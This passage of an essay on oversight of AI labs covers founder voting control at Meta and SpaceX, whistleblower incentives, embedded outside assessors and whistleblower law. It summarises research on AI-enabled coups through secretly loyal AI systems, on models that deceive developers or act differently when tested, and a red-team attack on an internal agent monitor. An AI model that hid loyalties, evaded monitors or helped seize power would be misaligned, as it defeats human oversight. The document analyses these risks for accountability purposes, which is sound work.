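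Anthropic's trustees can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report at any time, a power that OpenAI's old board seems to have lacked. The trustees must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures, though not on whether the results were safe. METR and Accenture have assessors at Anthropic, who may also give the trustees information.

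To use the power well, the trustees need to know when to be suspicious. A report from an engineer who has found the monitoring switched off should prompt an outside review, but the RSP only requires Anthropic to tell the board, so the trustees would depend on a director to pass it on. Anthropic could easily fix this by sending every report to a trustee and the RSO at the same time. The RSO could still start investigating the same day.

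## Meta and SpaceX: AI labs under one person's control

Anthropic's founders have extra votes, an idea Lichtenberg traces to Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies, but a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. No such trust limits Zuckerberg or Musk. Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman of Meta, and Musk holds the same posts at SpaceX, which bought his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. Each has enough votes to choose his company's directors. An auditor at either company can take her findings to the board, but if they are about the chief executive, he can replace the directors who believe her.

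### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Many founders keep control by creating two classes of shares. Suppose the public owns 90 million Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder owns 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, so he can elect every director even if all the other shareholders oppose him.

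If s is the fraction of the shares he owns, his fraction of the votes is

10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

which is more than half whenever s is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. He could therefore sell nearly a tenth of his own shares and still win every vote.

The founder also pays for only a small part of his mistakes. If the company in the example had to pay a $1 billion fine, he would bear about $100 million of it through his shares. The other shareholders would bear the rest, although they could not have stopped whatever led to the fine.

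### Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes

In April 2026 Meta had 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The Class B shares were 13% of the total but carried 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg must own nearly all of them, since the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his voting power at just over 61%. (PRI is a network of investors.)

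His majority is larger in practice because some other shareholders do not vote. Attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after its annual meeting in May imply that Class B shares had 66% of the votes present, so a proposal backed by every Class A share present but no Class B shares would have lost by 34% to 66%. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and supporters of one such proposal, also on PRI's website, say that 84% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024.

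Musk has an even larger majority. In August 2026 he disclosed that he held 48.4% of SpaceX's shares and more than 82% of the votes, according to trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026). His share of the votes has probably risen since. SpaceX's Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares, which carry fewer votes, when their owner sells them, so Musk's share of the votes grows when other early investors sell. The share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that by mid-October he had about 86% of the votes and 98% of the Class B shares, if he still held all the shares he owned when the company went public that summer.

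SpaceX's Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of eight, according to *S-1/A#2*, a June 2026 version of the company's prospectus. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Investors pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal provision "not common", because boards usually keep the power to remove a chief executive, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

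Musk's control could also pass to an heir. Class B shares keep their ten votes each in some transfers within a family, so someone who has never founded or run a company could inherit the power to choose the board.

### Why some investors accept founder control

Meta's directors opposed the 2026 proposal for equal votes, arguing in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the present structure lets the board and management focus on the long term. Investors who want quick profits can push a company to cut spending that would pay off later, and a founder with most of the votes can ignore them. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. It told investors that its AI business would need several years of heavy investment before it made steady profits. A chief executive without Musk's voting control might have had to spend less.

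Founder control could also help with safety. If a founder delayed a profitable model by six months to fix a danger, shareholders could complain but could not dismiss him. He could decide quickly, and everyone would know who was responsible. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, the directors tried to restrain the chief executive by firing him, but pressure from his staff and the company's largest investor led to his reinstatement within five days.

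But a founder can just as easily ignore shareholders who want more caution. In 2026 investors holding more than $800 million of Meta's shares asked the company to study whether it could tie executives' pay to children's safety, according to ICCR (2026), a group of investors that campaigns on social issues. They could not win the vote without Zuckerberg's support.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to Musk before SpaceX went public. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it accepts that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value", but it believes that unequal voting rights tend to entrench managers and reduce a company's value over the longer term. It asked SpaceX for a single class of voting shares or, failing that, for unequal voting rights to expire within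 a limited period. Its general policy is that they should expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

SpaceX's prospectus set no expiry date for the founder's extra votes. A seven-year limit would be a reasonable compromise for a pension fund, which may hold shares for decades, but it would do much less for the safety of AI models. A lab that released a major model every 110 days, the average gap that Gomez and colleagues cite, would release about 23 before the founder lost those votes.

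Founder control is good for safety when the founder cares about safety and hears about the dangers. His votes let him act carefully, but they also give everyone else less reason to tell him he is wrong.

### When the report is about the founder

Suppose an internal auditor finds that the chief executive ordered staff to skip safety tests the company had promised, and reports this to the board.

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could use his votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk, but they could investigate, vote against his plans, or resign and explain why in public.

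Directors at both companies know this in advance, so the founder may never need to threaten anyone. He can also choose agreeable directors from the start, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors.

This changes the calculation for the invented auditor at an AI lab. When the board reads her report and only the board can dismiss her, she speaks, because p × B is $175,000 and q × L is $80,000. If the report is about a founder who controls the board, she might lower p from 0.7 to 0.2 and raise q from 0.1 to 0.3. Then p × B falls to $50,000 and q × L rises to $240,000, so she keeps quiet. But if the report is about the finance chief, and she believes the founder would be furious about what she found, she might raise p to 0.9. Then p × B is $225,000 and q × L is still $80,000, so she is more willing to speak than she would be at an ordinary company.

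A founder with a majority of the votes can therefore be a good check on everyone except himself. WorldCom's auditors had a better chance of exposing the fraud there after the board forced out the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. SpaceX's board could not have forced out its chief executive, Elon Musk.

A director listed as "independent" can still owe her seat to the founder, because the label mainly means that she has no job at the company or significant business with it. Meta lists 11 of its 12 board nominees for 2026 as independent, and only independent directors sit on the committee that sets pay and nominates directors. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of the exemptions that Nasdaq allows when one person has most of the votes. These exemptions let it do without a majority of independent directors and without fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but they do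 not cover the audit committee.

Directors can also move into management. Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board and now helps lead the part of the company that builds its computing infrastructure. One of Anthropic's trustees similarly left to become an executive there. Directors who see that such jobs exist could become more lenient toward management, though nothing suggests that Powell McCormick was.

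Musk's other businesses add to the problem at SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) shows that he controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI. In its latest quarterly report, SpaceX disclosed that it was evaluating a combination with Tesla, the carmaker he also runs. A director who thought such a deal was bad for SpaceX would have to oppose Musk, who can remove her from the board.

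### Legal duties, lawsuits and regulators

Directors owe their legal duties to the company, even if one shareholder put them on the board. If they break those duties, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. In Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, someone with a single share can bring one. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a derivative suit over Facebook's handling of users' privacy.

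SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and it has since used new Texas laws to make such suits much harder:

- Shareholders need to hold 3% of the company to bring a derivative suit. At the price SpaceX set for its shares when it went public, that was about $53 billion.
- They have to use the Texas Business Court, or arbitration if another court refuses to send the case there. They give up their right to a jury and cannot sue as a group.
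- Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder has to overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.

The last rule would make it hard to hold directors liable if they read an auditor's warning and carelessly did nothing. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may reject some of these provisions. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but nobody has yet tested SpaceX's view that shareholders must bring even federal securities claims in a state court.

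SpaceX shareholders cannot easily put a proposal to a vote either. They must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Musk has more than 80% of the votes, so nobody else can meet that requirement without asking him.

Even an easy right to sue would protect the public only indirectly, because directors owe their duties to the company, and releasing a dangerous model could be profitable. Directors of an ordinary company have less room to put safety ahead of profit than directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

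Regulators and public prosecutors can act without shareholders' votes. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms while sexual predators targeted children there, according to ICCR. That equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. But more than 2,000 other cases were pending, and together they could cost far more. The main weakness of this check is that it works slowly and usually after the harm. It also depends on evidence from inside the company.

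### What the companies disclose, and two Meta insiders

Meta tells investors more than SpaceX does about how its board oversees risk. In 2025, Meta created one committee for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy. Its directors report that they oversaw the company's AI work, including its most advanced models, but they mostly mention talent, infrastructure, investment and products. It is unclear how closely they examine whether a model is too dangerous to release. SpaceX warned in June 2026 that it had not finished setting up the management and controls for its AI business or tested its financial controls to the standard required of public companies.

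Both labs published rules in 2025 for managing catastrophic risks from their models, and both leave their own managers to apply them. Because both companies are listed, their audit committees must accept confidential complaints about the accounts. It is unconfirmed whether either company gives AI researchers a similar way to tell its directors about a dangerous model, as Anthropic partly does.

The best-documented conflicts with either founder concern Meta's social networks, not its AI models. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the SEC and Congress. She told senators in October 2021 that Zuckerberg had more than half the shareholder votes and that nobody but himself held him accountable. Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit ahead of safety.

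On the day Frances Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar emailed Zuckerberg about the harassment and unwanted sexual advances that teenagers faced on Instagram. Béjar, a former engineering director, had returned to advise Instagram. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied.

Neither case shows that Zuckerberg punished anyone. Haugen had already resigned, and Zuckerberg could have left Béjar's email unanswered for many reasons. But if Zuckerberg did nothing about Béjar's concerns, nobody inside the company could overrule him. Haugen and Béjar both eventually took what they knew to Congress.

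There is less public evidence about xAI. In early 2026, news outlets quoted unnamed insiders who said Musk had resisted safeguards on xAI's chatbot, Grok. Anonymous accounts cannot establish what he decided or why, and xAI's staff may be less willing to give their names.

### AI could make it easier to do without staff

Staff at a founder-controlled company can still leave. Musk can outvote every other SpaceX shareholder, but the company warns investors that it relies heavily on key employees and that none of them has a fixed-term contract.

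Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of limit on a leader's power. They are mainly worried about a small group seizing control of a country, and they name the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to try. Their argument has five steps:

1. Leaders need other people to get things done. In their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on others to keep power, because governments need civil servants and armies need soldiers.
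2. Those people can refuse. A leader therefore has to avoid orders that too many of them would reject.
3. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could do much of this work instead.
4. The people in charge of an institution could make its AI systems loyal to them alone.
5. A leader with enough loyal AI systems could then go ahead without the people who might have refused.

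Plenty of evidence supports the first two steps, including the threat by OpenAI's staff to resign in 2023. The third depends on how capable AI becomes, and the fourth on who decides how it behaves. The range of orders a human engineer will accept, which Simon called her "area of acceptance", depends on her conscience, her other job offers and what her colleagues think of her. For an AI system, that range depends largely on the company that trains it, so a founder who controls the company could have the range widened.

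Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. Someone could give AI systems a secret, hard-to-detect loyalty, so that they appear to serve the company or a government but actually serve one person. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves, leaving everyone else without equally good AI to help them notice or resist what that group does.

To counter these dangers, they propose that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even the head of the company that built them. Labs should let independent experts look for secret loyalties, record how their own staff use the strongest systems, avoid giving one person sole access to those systems, and be more open about what their models can do.

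These proposals are sensible, but at Meta or SpaceX the founder could overrule whoever applied them. They would protect people from him only if someone he cannot dismiss, such as a regulator or an outside assessor, could check that the rules were still in force.

### How much of the work would AI have to do?

Staff can lose their veto before AI can do all of a lab's work, because the founder needs only enough loyal employees to do the rest. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 100 would stay whatever the founder did. If it takes 200 people to keep the lab running, a walkout by the other 900 stops it. But if AI takes over half of that essential work, the 100 who would stay are enough, and the founder can let the others go.

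But it matters whose work AI cannot yet do. If the lab cannot train a model without five particular engineers, and none of them is among the loyal 100, those five can stop the founder by themselves. They could also act together more easily than hundreds of people could. Partial automation could therefore leave a few employees with more power than they have today. The founder would have good reason to fill those posts with people he trusted, pay them extremely well, and automate their work next.

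The founder would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI cannot easily use people to control the AI at the same time. A founder who dismissed most of his engineers would have fewer people to tell him if his systems stopped following his orders. This gives a careful founder a selfish reason to keep independent-minded staff, but he might not notice the danger, or might think he would fall behind if he waited while competitors automated.

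A lab with no staff would still need electricity, chips, customers and permission from governments. A court could fine it, and a power company could cut it off. These are good reasons to doubt that the head of a lab could easily take over a country, but they are less reassuring about ordinary misconduct. A founder could release a model that his safety team considers dangerous without AI that can plan a coup, as long as he had enough people and machines to finish the release after the team resigned. His suppliers and customers may never learn that anyone objected.

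Outsiders learn about such objections mostly from employees. Cynthia Cooper's team found the false entries at WorldCom, and a whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's survey of its engineers. If a lab kept only 100 people, all chosen for their loyalty, it would have fewer employees who could refuse an order or might report one. Regulators would then have to rely on whatever records the AI systems kept and on people inside the lab whom the founder did not employ.

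## Outside assessors inside AI labs in 2026

If a founder replaced most of his staff with AI, regulators would have to rely partly on people inside the lab whom he did not employ. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let in embedded assessors, who work for outside organisations but have access to some of a lab's internal systems and staff. The lab cannot dismiss them the way OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers that autumn. But it chose them, decides much of what they may see, and can keep confidential material out of their reports. Whether Meta or SpaceX has made similar arrangements is unconfirmed.

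### Two promises and an accord

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them.

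Giving outside assessors access to AI companies was the first step of a plan to slow AI development, and Anthropic took it without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said the assessors would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Under the plan, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

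Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him offering outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Companies also made a vaguer commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises it as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge by hiring a firm to run a few tests, without letting anyone see how it trains its models.

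Labs had worked with outside testers for years. OpenAI, for example, has given them access to its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a model just before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage while only the company is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

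### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they pursue the aims their developers intended, and test the safeguards around them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building general capacity for this kind of work.

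METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, followed on 15 October, when six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave them equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also works with the assessor SecureBio and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

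Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions. EconoTimes reports that these are limited to set categories of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what belongs in each. METR, which has to work under the terms, described them more broadly in November, writing that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Either version could cover much of what METR's staff went inside Anthropic to examine. METR may still tell readers that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

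Anthropic says that assessors should not own shares in a lab or depend on it. Accenture is an odd choice of assessor by that standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is probably too large to need the fees. But reporting that Anthropic's models were unsafe would embarrass Accenture, because it uses them so widely, and could damage its relations with an important supplier.

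### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will test: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on a study which found that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, according to Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

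METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI set the subject, but METR can decide what to look for within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the software used to detect misbehaviour.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

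| Assessor | Who pays | What it may see | How long it lasts | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Terms unconfirmed |
| METR at Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise | METR, but Anthropic can redact |
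| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | The inner workings of models in training | Unconfirmed | Goodfire will publish some findings; terms unconfirmed |
| METR at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Versions of one model, with transcripts and monitoring records from its training | Unconfirmed | Terms unconfirmed |
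| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on unreleased models |

The lab picked the organisation in every case. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

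None of the published terms gives an assessor a right to stay. OpenAI has little need for a power to end its pilots early, because they are short and it can decline to arrange another. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating access for the second.

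### When a finding rests on one employee's word

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

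In an invented example, an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing a training run. What readers learn depends on OpenAI's answer and on what else Apollo can see:

- OpenAI attests to her account. Apollo can publish the full story, perhaps without the name of the model, and readers know that the company accepts it.
- OpenAI refuses, but Apollo has monitoring records with a two-week gap. Apollo can publish the gap because it has found it independently, but not the reason for it. Readers learn that the monitor was off and may assume that it broke down.
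- OpenAI refuses, and Apollo has no records for that run. Apollo might write that it could not establish whether monitoring was continuous and that OpenAI declined an attestation on the subject. Readers learn that there is an open question, but not what the engineer said.

In the third case, readers cannot tell whether the allegation is true and OpenAI wants to hide it, or false and OpenAI was right not to confirm it.

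Some check on what employees say is reasonable, because an engineer may misunderstand why a monitor was off, or have a grudge against the manager who switched it off. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied on a memo of other people's accounts that its author had barely verified. But under this rule the company being assessed decides whether to confirm a claim about itself, and it has most to gain from refusing when the claim is both true and serious.

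A request for attestation could also expose the engineer. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI will have a short list of suspects as soon as Apollo asks about it, even if Apollo doesn't name her. This raises her chance of losing her job, the q in the comparison between p × B and q × L, before anyone outside the company has learned anything.

NPR reports that staff at Apollo, an outside assessor, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this works much less well when an assessor has never heard of the person who has the information.

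Transluce can bypass OpenAI's executives by taking disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also give the committee the complete, unredacted findings. The committee can stop a release, so findings withheld from the public can still reach people with the power to act on them. The committee has no power over dismissals, but this does not affect Transluce's staff because OpenAI does not employ them.

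### The first results

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers explain that they worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the Risk Report, so they had less confidential evidence to reveal.

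Two days later, METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise took place before the pilot began, so outsiders could already find problems at OpenAI without the access Altman had promised.

METR drew on much deeper access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. An assessor who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

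The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

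Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose of an essay about slowing down. But readers have to take a good deal on trust, because they cannot judge the redacted evidence for themselves. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together.

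Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors usually check claims against agreed methods, but no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety claims. Researchers cannot develop standards if the evidence stays private and everyone has to rely on somebody's judgment.

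It would help if Anthropic showed the same redacted evidence to a second assessor, who would publish her conclusions before reading METR's. This would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make assessors' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

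METR's review of the July models also appeared 113 days after the date it concerned. Gomez and colleagues cite about the same average gap between major AI models, so a review on that schedule may arrive too late to affect a release. It can still influence public debate. NPR reported that METR's findings about the speed of Anthropic's research worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

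OpenAI's pilot has produced no public results yet. Transluce planned to start in early December and finish about six weeks later, and Apollo's four months of work run well into 2027.

### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who has to specify in advance which documents and people she wants to see will mostly find problems she already suspected.

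OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but Anthropic made the same point in September and still gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own teams a month later.

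The terms suggest that OpenAI is also worried about security and confidentiality. Assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, and Transluce's staff use OpenAI's devices. Slack messages would show assessors far more than they need, including product plans and private remarks about colleagues. Outside organisations can also be easier to attack than a large lab. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive either time. OpenAI had also just accused three of its own researchers of mishandling sensitive information.

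These worries justify screening assessors, keeping them on company equipment and redacting their reports. They are a weaker reason for limiting whom assessors can talk to, because OpenAI can redact whatever an engineer tells them before it is published. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, but it gave METR broad access and then made extensive redactions, while OpenAI has restricted what most assessors can see. Anthropic's approach is better for readers, even though METR's November report has large gaps, because METR can tell them when it saw something important that it could not discuss. An assessor with restricted access may not know that such material exists.

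Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but he concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's public commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its promise under the White House accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's stronger commitment. OpenAI could still meet that commitment if the fuller assessments in 2027 come with much wider access.

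### Who should pay the assessors

When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it also said the system should not work this way in the long run. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or governments, but neither source exists yet, Stanciuc reports. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence.

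Anthropic is right about this. Auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful when a common fund paid them, though that was only one of several changes. If each lab paid into a fund, for example in proportion to its spending on training, no lab could save money by driving its assessor away. But a pooled fund would change little if each lab still picked its own assessor from the organisations the fund supported. Labs would not invite an assessor known for harsh reports, so that assessor would not be paid.

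Transluce has avoided the problem for now by taking no fee. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for risk assessments, so it should manage without money from any one lab. But donors favour organisations they already know, and they may have opinions about AI companies or own shares in them. A nonprofit that charges nothing may still want a lab's goodwill, because it needs the lab's permission to do its work.

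### What the lab can still do

Outside employment solves the problem that silenced the hypothetical auditor at an AI lab. That auditor's expected loss from speaking, q × L, was $240,000, mostly because of her unvested shares. An assessor employed by a nonprofit has no shares in the lab to lose, and her employer may well admire a tough report. Suppose she puts her chance of losing her job at 5% and the cost at $200,000. Then q × L is only $10,000. If B is still $250,000, she will speak even if she thinks her report has only a 5% chance of leading anyone to act, because 0.05 × $250,000 is $12,500, which exceeds her expected loss.

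The organisation has more to lose than she does. If OpenAI does not invite it back, it can no longer examine OpenAI's models from the inside. It may therefore sincerely believe that softening this year's report is justified if doing so lets it see more next year. METR is better placed than most because it works at several labs. A lab could also narrow the next agreement, for example by offering one training run instead of three, which would attract less attention than dismissing the assessor.

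SE Gyges goes further, arguing that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all, because Anthropic can revoke its access at any time, METR has too few staff, and the two are socially too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

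That was in September, and "at all" now looks too strong, because METR's November reports made public something unwelcome about Anthropic's warning threshold. But the point about revoking access still stands. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the officials who work inside banks to supervise them. A bank cannot send those officials away, because their authority comes from the law. Unless mandatory audits give AI assessors similar authority, AI companies can still send them away.

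Publicity gives outside assessors some protection. Apollo and Transluce can both explain the limits on their work, and Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A lab that narrows an assessor's access after a critical report would then have to do so in public. Disclosure should also cover the end of an arrangement, including the lab's reason and the assessor's reply.

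Publicity is much less help to employees who talk to the assessors. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI's list of approved employees may make such conversations safer for the people on it, because they know they have permission to talk. An engineer who is not on the list has more reason than before to avoid the assessors. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk by promising not to punish anyone for speaking honestly to an embedded assessor, and by letting the Safety and Security Committee decide whether it had broken the promise.

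## Legal protections for staff who report on AI developers

OpenAI could promise not to punish employees for talking to outside assessors, but it could break or withdraw that promise more easily than it could escape a law. California already forbids AI developers to retaliate against some of their safety staff, and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. New York removed similar protections from its law before the law took effect, and Congress has not passed a bill that would protect AI employees nationwide.

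### Why ordinary whistleblower law leaves gaps

The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has protected particular kinds of report, often after a scandal, as it did for reports of securities fraud after WorldCom. States have broader laws, but many of them protect only people who report illegal conduct. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

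That suits accounting, where detailed rules separate a false entry from an aggressive one. Far fewer rules apply to AI. Suppose an employee learns that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that executives plan to release it anyway. No American statute clearly forbids the release. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would originally have banned releases that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but legislators removed the ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The employee could therefore have no violation to report, even if they are right about the danger.

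The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter made this complaint. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) repeats it in arguing for a federal law written for the AI industry.

The gap is narrower in some states. Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law has also protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois has had a similar rule since 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower law has no such clause.

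### What SB 53 protects

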